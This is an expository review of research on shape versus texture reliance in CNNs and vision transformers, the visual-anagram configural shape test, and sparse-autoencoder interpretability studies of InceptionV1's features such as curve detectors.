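Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that the texture bias comes from convolution itself and that better training won't remove it. Kayyam trained small networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles, a task they could solve using either shape or texture. The networks followed texture when the two cues conflicted, and they also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Preference and reliance therefore agree here. But the same pattern appeared in an MLP, which has no convolution, so it is poor evidence that convolution is the cause.

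### What holds in both studies

Color matters least of the three cues in both sets of results. Removing it lowered every network's accuracy less than weakening texture did, and less than the 6 × 6 shuffle or the distortion did.

In both studies, transformers also lose less accuracy than CNNs on average, whether the transformation targets shape or texture. They are therefore more robust to these changes, but this doesn't show that they rely more on shape. Only Burgert and colleagues report the large effect of the training recipe on ResNet-50, though nothing in the reply contradicts it.

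These tests do not consistently show that CNNs rely more on local shape than on texture, or the reverse. The result depends on which transformations the researchers use and how they match the transformations' strength.

It is also unclear how much of the transformers' advantage comes from attention. Most of the transformers that Burgert and colleagues compared are larger than the CNNs, and both studies include a CLIP ViT but no CLIP-trained CNN. The ConvNeXt and ViT that Vishniakov and colleagues matched for size, accuracy and training data would make a better test, especially if both shape transformations were applied to them.

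## Recognizing objects when only the arrangement of parts differs

Shuffling an image rearranges an object's parts, but it also cuts through them. To test whether a network uses the arrangement, researchers need images that differ only in arrangement. The letters T and L, for example, both consist of one long and one short stroke, and differ only in how the strokes meet. This arrangement is called configural shape, while the shape of the individual parts is called local shape. *Learning Object Focused Attention* (Trivedy, Almalki and Latecki, 2025) gives a rabbit's ears as an example of local shape that may be enough to identify the animal, whatever the rest of it looks like.

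Neither the cue-conflict test nor the suppression tests show whether a network uses the arrangement of an object's parts or only the parts themselves. A network can follow the shape in a cue-conflict image because of a single part, such as the ears. If it still recognizes a shuffled image, it may be able to use the arrangement but not need it. If it fails, the cause may be the false edges that shuffling creates.

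### Silhouettes with a flipped half

Early tests suggested that CNNs recognize parts and ignore how they fit together. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) concluded that CNNs can encode short stretches of contour but do not appear to represent global shape. In one experiment, recounted in *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023), they scrambled the parts of silhouettes that the networks had classified correctly, which destroyed the overall shape but kept many of the local edges.

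Nicholas Baker and James Elder developed this into a cleaner test in 2022. They cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the halves. The study's dataset, *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* (Baker, 2022), labels these images "Frankenstein" to distinguish them from whole and fragmented silhouettes. Frankenstein images have the right local features in the wrong places. They confused people but not the CNNs, and York University concluded in its press release, *Study* (2022), that CNNs, unlike people, don't see objects through configural shape.

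The test has limits. Flipping half of a symmetric shape, such as a frog seen from above, leaves it unchanged, and black silhouettes can hide subtle differences in arrangement. A Frankenstein bear is also still more like a bear than like any other animal on the list, so the test reveals a network's sensitivity to arrangement only when the network misclassifies the image. A network could detect that the legs point the wrong way and still classify the image as a bear.

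### Sixteen pieces, two animals

Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, solved this problem with pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, so that the arrangement determines the right answer. For example, the pieces show a wolf in one order and an elephant in another.

The researchers made the pairs with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, guided by a text prompt. The prompts asked for a painting of each animal in simple black paint on a gray background. If $z$ is the unfinished picture and $\Pi$ moves its 16 pieces into their second order, the noise estimate at each step is

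$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{wolf}}(z) + \Pi^{-1}\big(\epsilon_{\text{elephant}}(\Pi(z))\big)$$

The first term is the model's estimate of which noise to remove to make the picture look more like a wolf. For the second term, the model rearranges the picture, estimates which noise to remove to make it look more like an elephant, and puts that estimate back in the original order. Each step therefore improves both animals. This produces a 64 × 64 pixel picture, which a second round of diffusion enlarges to 256 × 256. The researchers then cut it into a 4 × 4 grid and rearrange the pieces to get the second image.

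The test uses nine animals: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf. It contains 72 pairs, or 144 images. The Configural Shape Score (CSS) is the share of pairs in which the network names both animals correctly:

$$\mathrm{CSS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\big]$$

Here $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two images of pair $i$, $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ are the right answers, and $f$ is the network's answer. The bracket equals 1 if both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Four imaginary networks illustrate why it matters to require both answers to be right.

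| Imaginary network | Images correct, of 144 | Pairs correct, of 72 | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses among the nine animals | 16 | 0.9 | 1.2% |
| Looks only at the pieces, ignoring their order | up to 72 | 0 | 0% |
| Is right half the time, independently for each image | 72 | 18 | 25% |
| Always uses the arrangement correctly | 144 | 72 | 100% |

The network that ignores the order gives the same answer to both images of a pair. It can get half of all the images right, well above the 11% chance level, but it can never get both images of a pair right. The chance level for pairs is 1/9 × 1/9 = 1/81.

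People took the same test. They saw each image for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of noise, and then chose one of nine icons. The best networks came close to the human score, but this comparison is rough because the study shows the human score only as a line on a chart and doesn't give the number of participants.

### Equal accuracy, very different scores

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 pretrained networks. The table lists the networks whose exact scores they give in the main comparisons, with the number of pairs calculated from each score.

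| Network | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Pairs correct | CSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Labels | – | 12 | 16.67% |
| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 76.35% | 17 | 23.61% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Self-supervised | 84.1% | 44 | 61.11% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Captions | 74.96% | 56 | 77.78% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Captions | – | 56 | 77.78% |

The comparison between the two ViT-B/16 models is the most informative. They have the same basic architecture and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, yet the SigLIP model recognizes 56 pairs and the supervised model recognizes 17. ImageNet accuracy is evidently a poor guide to whether a network can use the arrangement of parts. Attention across the whole image isn't enough to give a network this ability, since both models have it.

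SigLIP, like CLIP, learns to match images with their captions. Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores to objectives that connect local views with global ones. DINOv2's student network, for instance, sees a small crop and has to match its teacher's output for a larger view. Captions might have a similar effect, because a crop still has to match a description of the whole image. This is plausible, but the models also learned from different images, and the study doesn't vary the objective and the data separately.

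The supervised ViT and ResNet-50 differ by only five pairs out of 72, which could easily be chance. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary by the same group, says that supervised CNNs and supervised ViTs both fail the test. "Fail" is a little strong for ResNet-50, which got 12 pairs right when guessing would give about one, but the two supervised networks score much closer to each other than to the top models.

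### The missing convolutional networks

All the top models are ViTs, but the study can't rule out that a CNN could do as well, because it includes no CNN trained with captions or a DINO objective. Its CNNs learned mostly from labels, though some had also trained on very large image collections, including a ResNet-50 that was first trained on a billion Instagram images.

Doshi and colleagues tested only two self-supervised CNNs, both ConvNeXtV2 models that learned to fill in masked parts of images before training on ImageNet labels. They argue that masked reconstruction of pixels isn't enough to produce strong configural processing in ViTs either, so the only self-supervised objective they tested in CNNs is one they consider too weak. The nearest transformer counterparts are the Hiera models, which also learned by masked reconstruction but shrink their grid in stages, so they aren't plain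 ViTs.

The data therefore include no CNN-ViT pair trained with the same strong objective on the same images. The CLIP versions of ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 that Vishniakov and colleagues compared would fill this gap, and running them on 144 images would take minutes.

Evidence from faces suggests that convolution itself doesn't prevent a network from detecting how parts are arranged. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) found that two CNNs trained to recognize faces, an Inception network and a ResNet, detected changes in the arrangement of facial features as well as in the features themselves. All faces have the same parts in roughly the same order, so learning small differences in layout helps a network tell people apart. But detecting such a change is easier than recognizing a different animal from the same pieces, so the result doesn't predict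 how these CNNs would do on anagrams.

### How a ViT records position

One architectural detail, the way position is encoded, did make a large difference among supervised ViTs. The standard ViT-B/16 adds a learned position embedding to each token once, at the start. Other versions build relative position into attention. In rotary position embedding (RoPE), each layer rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on their tokens' positions, so the attention score for two tokens depends on the distance and direction between them.

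| Position information in a supervised ViT-B/16 | CSS |
|---|---|
| Learned embedding for each position (standard) | 23.61% |
| Relative position embedding | 38.89% |
| Mixed RoPE | 48.61% |
| RoPE | 51.38% |
| RoPE with position embedding | 51.38% |
| Mixed RoPE with position embedding | 52.77% |

With RoPE, a ViT that learned only from labels gets about half of the pairs right, which weakens the claim that supervised training causes low scores. But some of the improvement may not come from the position information. Doshi and colleagues don't report whether the six versions shared a training recipe, and better recipes have raised other shape scores considerably.

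### Blocking attention between patches

Attention distance measures how far away a head gathers information, but not whether the network depends on that information. Doshi and colleagues tested this in DINOv2-B/14, which divides the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, by restricting attention in one layer at a time. They let each patch attend either only to patches within one or two steps, counted along rows and columns, or only to patches farther away. The CLS token could always attend to everything.

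Restricting patches to their close neighbors in a middle layer sharply lowered the CSS and changed the CLS token. The same restriction had much less effect in early and late layers. Blocking the close neighbors instead made little or no difference in any layer. The researchers conclude that DINOv2 first processes patches locally, then reinterprets them using distant parts of the image, and finally collects the results.

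Since the CLS token could still attend to every patch, the damage must come from patches no longer exchanging information with each other. In the middle layers, an ear patch seems to receive information about the rest of the animal before the CLS token attends to it, so a feature active on the ear's patch token may describe more than the ear.

The first condition blocks far more attention than the second, though. A patch and its neighbors within two steps make up at most 13 of the 256 patches, so the first condition blocks about 95% of the patches and the second only about 5%. Some of the difference in results may therefore reflect how much information is lost rather than how far it travels. A fairer comparison would let each patch attend to 13 randomly chosen distant patches. The second condition also doesn't show that long-range attention is sufficient on its own, as the researchers suggest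 it does, because neighboring patches can still exchange information in all the other layers.

Later layers might compensate for restricted attention in a single layer, so the researchers also restricted attention in all layers before a given point, or all layers after it, in DINOv2 models of four sizes. The final CLS token again depended most on the middle layers. The supervised ViT-B/16 was less sensitive to restrictions on long-range attention, as expected of a model that uses it less. Its CSS is a poor measure of this because a score of 24% has little room to fall, but its CLS token also changed less.

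Masking attention isn't possible in a CNN, so Doshi and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 and EVA-CLIP by measuring cosine similarity at each layer, both between images with the same pieces but different animals and between images with different pieces but the same animal. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, images with the same pieces were more alike than images with the same animal. Just past the middle layers, the animal began to affect similarity, and by the final layers sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, images with the same pieces stayed more alike through the final layer.

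### Clues at the seams

Rearranging the pieces also changes which pieces touch. A network might recognize the wolf from a bit of contour that crosses a seam, without using the overall arrangement. BagNets are a good check on this, because they add up evidence from small windows and ignore where the windows are. When two images contain the same pieces, almost the only differences a BagNet can detect are at the seams.

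The BagNets with receptive fields of 9, 17 and 33 pixels got two, one and four pairs right, although their ImageNet accuracies were 41%, 55% and 61%. Clues within 33 pixels are therefore nearly useless for this task. But the pieces are 64 pixels wide, so this control doesn't rule out clues from somewhat larger areas, such as two neighboring pieces that together form a head, which a network could use without processing the whole animal. Testing BagNets with receptive fields of 65 or 129 pixels would show how much of the arrangement a network needs.

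### Shape bias can rise without configural shape

Stylized training, adversarial training and Top-K activation all raise shape bias substantially, but Doshi and colleagues found that these methods raised the CSS only modestly or not at all. Across the 86 networks, the correlation between the CSS and shape bias was 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other, even with a corrected version of shape bias that also takes into account how many shapes the network names correctly.

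*Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) reports scores on a related measure, the configural shape index. The index is based on how similar a network's activations for a photograph are to its activations for an altered version. It is the average similarity after shifting, rotating or resizing the photograph, which preserves the shape, minus the similarity after shuffling it, which destroys the shape. A network scores 1 if the first three changes leave its activations the same and shuffling reduces the similarity to 0.

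| Change to the network | Change in shape bias | Change in configural index |
|---|---|---|
| Stylized training (ResNet-50) | +0.60 | +0.01 |
| Adversarial training (ResNet-50) | +0.51 | +0.08 |
| Training guided by a diffusion model (AlexNet) | +0.38 | +0.045 |
| Top-K activation | +0.47 | −0.05 |

The effect of adversarial training isn't trivial compared with the standard ResNet-50's index of 0.24. The other results clearly show that a network can follow shape nearly every time shape and texture conflict, yet remain almost as insensitive to the arrangement of parts as before. After stylized training, ResNet-50 seems to rely on local shape where it used to rely on texture.

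### Objections to the anagram test

The images are generated paintings, while ImageNet consists mostly of photographs. SigLIP learned from captioned web images, which probably include many more paintings, so part of its lead could come from familiarity with the style. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring networks can classify single anagram images. But a network that looks only at the pieces can get half of the single images right, so familiarity could still explain part of the lead. Measuring each network's accuracy on ordinary, unpaired paintings in the same style would help show how much the style matters. If a network recognizes only 60% of them, it will probably fail many pairs for reasons unrelated to arrangement.

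Photographic anagrams would be even better, but they are hard to make. The newer generator in *Structure-Semantic Co-optimized Latent Diffusion Model for Fast Visual Anagram Synthesis* (2026) still does relatively poorly on realistic styles and does not give satisfying results for jigsaw rearrangements.

The nine categories are all animals, so the results may not apply to tools, vehicles or furniture. Most networks score ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which the researchers map to the nine animals using Baker and Elder's list. The animal with the highest-scoring label counts as the network's answer. "Lizard" has eleven labels and "bunny" only three, which gives "lizard" more chances to be chosen. Only 49 labels count, and none are dog breeds, so a network that scores "German shepherd" highest for the wolf can still get credit for "wolf". Kim and colleagues criticized the cue-conflict test for ignoring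 answers in the same way.

SigLIP doesn't go through this conversion, because the researchers compare its image vectors directly with text for the nine animals. That could give it an advantage over the supervised ViT, but it can't explain the whole pattern, since DINOv2 and EVA-CLIP use ImageNet labels and also score high.

The pieces don't match perfectly, either. Before testing, the researchers crop each 256-pixel image to its central 224 pixels, which removes 23% of its area. A piece at the edge loses a strip that is visible when the same piece is in the middle. The BagNets' low scores suggest that these strips provide little useful information.

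To check that 72 pairs were enough, Doshi and colleagues made 1,440 more in the same way and retested all 86 networks. Scores on the two sets correlated at 0.99, so the ranking is very unlikely to be a fluke of the original pairs. The other objections remain, because the new images have the same style, animals and label conversion.

### Follow-up work in 2026

The direct follow-ups come from the same group, so an independent replication would be valuable. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for the reason why DINOv2 handles arrangement better than a supervised ViT-B/16. It splits each patch token into three parts:

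$$f^{(p)}(x) = \mu_1 + \mu_{\text{pos}}^{(p)} + \mu_{\text{content}}^{(p)}(x)$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the average token over all images and positions. The positional part is the average token at position $p$ minus $\mu_1$. The content part is the remainder, which depends on the image.

The study applied this method to 5,000 ImageNet images. In DINOv2, the positional components kept the layout of a flat, two-dimensional grid through all twelve layers, while in the supervised ViT they had collapsed almost to a line by layer 5. The content also changed more from early to late layers in DINOv2 than in the supervised ViT, where it stayed fairly similar. The researchers propose that to recognize a whole object, a network has to keep track of where the object's parts are while it updates what each part means.

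This would also explain why RoPE helps supervised ViTs, since it supplies position information again in every layer. But the evidence comes from only two networks, which differ in training data and patch size as well as objective. The study also doesn't include the experiment of flattening DINOv2's positional grid and measuring the CSS, which would show whether the grid matters.

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) suggests that supervised ViTs use shape more than their anagram scores imply. It examined whether ViTs represent which side of a contour belongs to the object. Probes could decode this from supervised, self-supervised and caption-trained ViTs, and in several models randomizing the textures did not reduce the probes' performance. Telling an object from its background is easier than recognizing a different animal in the same 16 pieces, so a supervised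 ViT could do it well and still have a low anagram score.

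## What sparse autoencoders do, and what they found in convolutional networks

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to identify the separate pieces of information a layer contains, which shape tests and similarity scores don't show. It learns to rebuild the layer's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Each entry, called an SAE feature, has a direction in activation space and an activation for every input. If the method works, each feature stands for one recognizable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle.

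### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers first tried to understand CNNs one neuron at a time, where a neuron means one channel of a layer. Much of this work used InceptionV1, a CNN from 2014 also known as GoogLeNet. Some of its neurons were easy to describe, such as those that responded to curves at a particular orientation. Others were polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. One well-known example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

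According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons are polysemantic because networks represent more features than they have neurons. A layer with 100 neurons has at most 100 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore fit in extra features by giving each one a direction that combines several neurons. Because these directions are not exactly at right angles, the features can interfere with one another. If two features have directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1, activating the first by an amount $a$ changes the reading along the second by $a\,(d_1 \cdot d_2)$. This does little harm as long as few features are active at once, which is plausible for images, since most parts of most photographs contain neither a car nor a cat.

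On this account, a neuron looks polysemantic because it helps represent several features, each of which may still be simple. The directions of these features are hard to find. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) used an SAE to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and researchers soon tried the same method on InceptionV1.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

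The basic version of an SAE consists of two steps and a training loss:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f(x) + b_d$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

Here $x$ is one activation vector. The encoder uses $W_e$ and $b_e$ to compute a score for each feature, and the ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation $f_i(x)$ by that feature's direction $d_i$ (a column of $W_d$), then sums the results and the offset $b_d$ to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

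The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes activations. A feature therefore stays active only if it reduces the first term by more than it increases the second, which $\lambda$ scales. Without the factor $\lVert d_i\rVert$, the SAE could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

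Suppose a layer has three channels, and their values at one position, relative to their averages, are $x = (-0.8,\ 1.9,\ 1.0)$. The dictionary has five entries. The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and all biases are zero, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Entry | Direction | Score | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | −0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.00 | 2.0 |
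| 3 | (−0.6, −0.8, 0) | −1.04 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5 | (0, 0, −1) | −1.00 | 0 |

Two entries are active, and the reconstruction is 2.0 × (−0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 0, 1) = (−1.2, 1.6, 1.0). The error is (0.4, 0.3, 0), with a squared length of 0.25. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (2.0 + 1.0) = 0.3, and the total loss is 0.55.

The dictionary also illustrates superposition, since it fits five features into three channels. Entries 1, 2 and 3 all use the first channel, so anyone who studied that channel alone would find it polysemantic. When entry 2 is active by itself, it pushes the scores of entries 1 and 3 below zero, and the ReLU removes this interference.

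### TopK and BatchTopK

As a side effect, the activity penalty pushes activations below the values that would give the best reconstruction. In the example, lowering entry 4's activation from 1.0 to 0.95 adds only 0.0025 to the squared error and reduces the penalty by 0.005, so the total loss falls.

A TopK SAE has no penalty. It keeps the $k$ highest scores for each activation vector and sets the rest to zero:

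$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

With $k$ = 2, the example stays the same. With $k$ = 1, only entry 2 remains, and the squared error rises from 0.25 to 1.25.

A fixed $k$ gives a patch of blank sky as many active features as a bird's head. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of active features per vector, by keeping the $n \times k$ highest scores in a batch of $n$ activation vectors. Suppose $k$ is 1 and the batch contains the vector above and a second one whose highest score is 0.6. BatchTopK keeps the scores of 2.0 and 1.0 from the first vector and none from the second. After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the ranking, so that a feature's activation doesn't depend on the other images in the batch.

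### Measuring the fit

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction errors with the variation in the activations themselves:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

The sums run over many activation vectors, and $\bar{x}$ is their average. For the single vector in the example, this would be 0.25 / 5.25, or about 5%. Many studies report $R^2$ instead, which is 1 minus the FVU.

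A low FVU means little without the number of active features, because allowing more active features or adding entries to the dictionary generally improves the reconstruction, whether or not the features become easier to interpret. The number of dead features, which never or almost never activate, is also useful to know. Dead features can take up most of a dictionary. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, mentions an SAE for a language model in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive.

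The most practical measure is the network's accuracy when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. If a CNN's accuracy falls from 70% to 69%, the SAE has kept nearly everything the later layers need for classification. The FVU doesn't measure this, because a direction that explains little variance may still determine the predicted class.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) measured how much error DINOv3 can tolerate by storing its activations with less and less precision. Classification and segmentation performance hardly dropped until $R^2$ fell to about 0.8, but depth estimation needed an $R^2$ of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. These figures are at best a rough guide for a CNN's SAE, because they come from a ViT and because rounding spreads small errors over all directions, whereas an SAE can lose one feature completely.

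### From one vector to a convolutional layer

An SAE usually treats each position in a convolutional layer's grid as a separate example. InceptionV1's mixed3b layer has a 28 × 28 grid and 480 channels, so one photograph gives 784 vectors of 480 numbers. The SAE uses the same dictionary at every position, which makes its encoder equivalent to a convolution with 1 × 1 filters. Each SAE feature therefore has its own feature map, and if the CNN's activations shift across the grid, the SAE's activations shift with them.

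Most positions in the grid show background and have small activations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, sampled ten positions from each ImageNet photograph, choosing those with large activations more often, and trained each SAE on about 5 billion samples. Bozoukov took only the ten positions with the largest activation vectors and trained each SAE on about a billion samples. Both sampling methods save computation, but they train the SAE on few or no weak activations. The SAE could therefore reconstruct the sampled positions well but do badly when its reconstructions replace the activations across the whole grid.

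From mixed3a onward, every InceptionV1 layer also has parallel branches for 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 filters and for pooling, and it joins their outputs into one vector. An SAE can take the whole vector or only one branch's part of it as input. The two studies give each dictionary's size as a multiple of the number of channels, so the totals in the table are those multiples times InceptionV1's channel counts.

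| Layer | Input to the SAE | Channels | Dictionary entries | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Whole layer | 64 | 128 | Gorton |
| conv2d1 | Whole layer | 64 | 256 | Gorton |
| conv2d2 | Whole layer | 192 | 768 | Gorton |
| mixed3a | 3 × 3 branch | 128 | 1,024 | Gorton |
| mixed3b | 5 × 5 branch | 96 | 768 | Gorton |
| mixed4a to mixed4d | Whole layer | about 500 | about 8,000 | Bozoukov |
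| mixed4e | Whole layer | 832 | about 13,000 | Bozoukov |

Gorton used ReLU SAEs with an activity penalty. Bozoukov used TopK with $k$ = 32, so fewer than 1 in 200 features are active at any position, and made the encoder a transposed copy of the decoder to reduce the number of dead features. Neither study reports FVU or the accuracy of InceptionV1 with reconstructed activations, so we don't know how much of what the layer does these SAEs capture. The evidence that they work is that people can make sense of their features.

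### The missing curve detectors

The curve detectors in mixed3b were the best-understood neurons in InceptionV1. In 2020, Nick Cammarata and colleagues tested them with synthetic images of curves that varied in orientation and radius. They expressed each response in standard deviations of the neuron's activation to show how unusual it was. They then plotted each neuron's responses around a circle, with distance from the center showing the strength of the response at each orientation, so a curve detector looks like a petal. The petals of the known neurons covered the circle unevenly and left gaps at some orientations.

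Gorton repeated the test with SAE features from the 5 × 5 branch. Some features closely matched the known neurons, and others had petals in several of the gaps. This is the strongest result in the study, because the synthetic curves test the features without relying on anyone's impression of what they mean. But Gorton shows only a subset of the new detectors, and the SAE received only 96 of the layer's 480 channels.

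A network can represent an orientation that has no neuron of its own. If one neuron responds most strongly to curves at 40° and another to curves at 80°, a curve at 60° may activate both moderately. An SAE can represent this combination with a direction between those of the two neurons.

### Cleaner features and split neurons

In each of the five layers, Gorton also presents a feature that is easier to describe than the neuron that contributes most to it. One feature in conv2d1 detects a brightness gradient. Researchers had been unable to classify the neuron that contributes most to it, and the SAE divides that neuron's activity among features for brightness gradients at various orientations, color contrast and more complex stripe patterns. In mixed3b, a neuron that responds more strongly to boundaries with fur on one side contributes to two features, a general boundary detector and one specific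 to fur.

The clearest case of a split neuron is number 359 in mixed3b, which responds to curves at two very different orientations. Three SAE features account for most of its activity. Two are ordinary curve detectors, one for each orientation, but the third responds to both, as the neuron does. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher activity penalty. As the penalty rose, the third feature's maximum activation fell and those of the other two rose.

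That fits the suspicion, but it also shows that the split depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Results from three penalty values can't show which decomposition InceptionV1 itself uses. Removing each feature and checking which later neurons change would be a more direct test.

Most of the other evidence consists of images that activate a feature and synthetic images optimized to activate it. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain how both can mislead. Retrieved images depend on the dataset and on the investigator's cutoff, so a small change in the cutoff can make a feature seem to mean something else. Optimized images can activate a feature strongly without resembling anything in a real photograph. Gorton reduced the problem with retrieved images by sampling from ten levels of activation instead of showing only the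 strongest examples. The sampled images are still a selection. Gorton describes the study as a very early report that doesn't try to establish the general trend systematically.

### One curve feature or many

An SAE may not be able to show how many curve detectors mixed3b has, because curve orientation is continuous. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the SAEs could slightly lower their loss by covering the circle with more features, each active on a smaller arc. A larger dictionary may therefore contain more curve detectors for the same CNN.

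Fel and colleagues tested this idea on InceptionV1 with a different kind of dictionary. Their block-sparse featurizer groups directions into blocks and keeps the blocks with the largest overall activation. Within an active block, it can use any combination of the directions. For a block that represents curves, the overall activation shows whether a curve is present, and the combination of directions shows its orientation.

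A single block with 16 directions stayed active for curves at every orientation. To see how it encodes the angle $\theta$, the researchers split its output into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on during a full turn:

$$m(\theta) = \bar{m} + \sum_{\omega \ge 1}\big(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta + b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\big)$$

The first three waves explained 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The first distinguishes all orientations over 360°. The second repeats after 180°, so it doesn't distinguish a curve from the same curve turned upside down. Earlier work had noticed neurons with this 180° symmetry, and Fel and colleagues suggest that they read from the second wave.

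The researchers conclude that the number of SAE curve features is an artifact of the SAE, not a property of the network. There is good evidence that one block can describe the whole family, but weaker evidence that InceptionV1 uses the family as a unit, since that depends on what later layers do with it. The researchers also ran a simulation with known circles and spheres, where ordinary SAE features recovered 53% of the variance of each and blocks recovered 93% to 97%. Much of that gap is unavoidable because a single direction can't reconstruct a circle.

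Gorton's finding holds in a modified form. InceptionV1 represents curves at orientations for which it has no dedicated neuron, but the number of new detectors depends as much on the dictionary as on the CNN.

### Features that rotate

Another variant builds the relation between orientations into the training. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, rotated each photograph to 16 angles and mirrored each rotated copy, which gives 32 versions. The encoder receives mixed3b's activations at one point in the original photograph, and the decoder learns to predict the activations at the corresponding point in all 32 versions. Each feature's direction therefore has 32 blocks, one per version.

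Two features belong to the same family if a rotation or reflection turns one into the other. To measure this, Gorton rearranges the blocks of the second feature in all 32 ways and takes the highest cosine similarity:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g \in G}\ \cos\big(d_i,\ g(d_j)\big)$$

On a two-dimensional map based on these scores, the features formed clusters that largely matched families known from earlier studies of neurons, and the families were more distinct than with an ordinary SAE. Comparing the blocks within one feature also shows its symmetry. Curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature matched itself after 180°, as expected. The symmetry result is easier to trust than the clusters because it comes from comparing blocks directly, while the clusters depend on a projection that can exaggerate the separation between groups.

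### Branch specialization

Gorton first trained SAEs on single branches, assuming that each feature would occupy the branch with the most suitable filter size. An SAE trained on all of mixed3b showed that this was often wrong. The most specialized features had about 80% of their positive weight in the 5 × 5 branch, and others had almost none there, but many were spread over several branches. Curve detectors were among the most specialized, so the single-branch SAEs suited them unusually well. The same SAEs would have missed or distorted features that span branches.

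Bozoukov trained sparse autoencoders on whole layers and looked for branch specialization in mixed4a to mixed4e. In mixed4a, the features in the 5 × 5 branch responded to complex geometric shapes. In mixed4b, they mostly responded to animals in particular positions or poses. In mixed4c, they responded to a mixture of poses and general animal features, and in mixed4d and mixed4e to particular species. Color features in mixed4d relied heavily on the 1 × 1 branch, which makes sense because detecting color doesn't require information from neighboring positions.

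The strength of the specialization depends on how one calculates a branch's share. Animal-part features in mixed4d had shares of about 0.4 to 0.6 in the 5 × 5 branch, which supplies 64 of the layer's 528 channels. If the share is a sum of weights, 0.4 is well above the 0.12 that an even spread would give. If it is a ratio of vector lengths, as Bozoukov's references to a feature's norm suggest, an even spread would give $\sqrt{64/528} \approx 0.35$, so 0.4 is only slightly above it.

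Bozoukov also traced connections between layers by removing the activation most closely related to a feature, finding the activation in the next layer that changed most, and matching it to the most similar feature there. In one example, features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b led to an animal-face feature in mixed4c, which led to features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. The method goes beyond comparing pictures because it changes the network's activity. But this is a single example, with no comparison to the effect of removing an unrelated activation.

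### A challenge to the superposition account

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. Cammarata had helped find both the curve detectors and the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. According to the essay, nothing later in the network recovers the car feature from those neurons. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) recounts a simpler explanation for the cat-and-car neuron as well, which is that it detects a V shape common to both.

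Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version. With less room, the networks' neurons covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated things.

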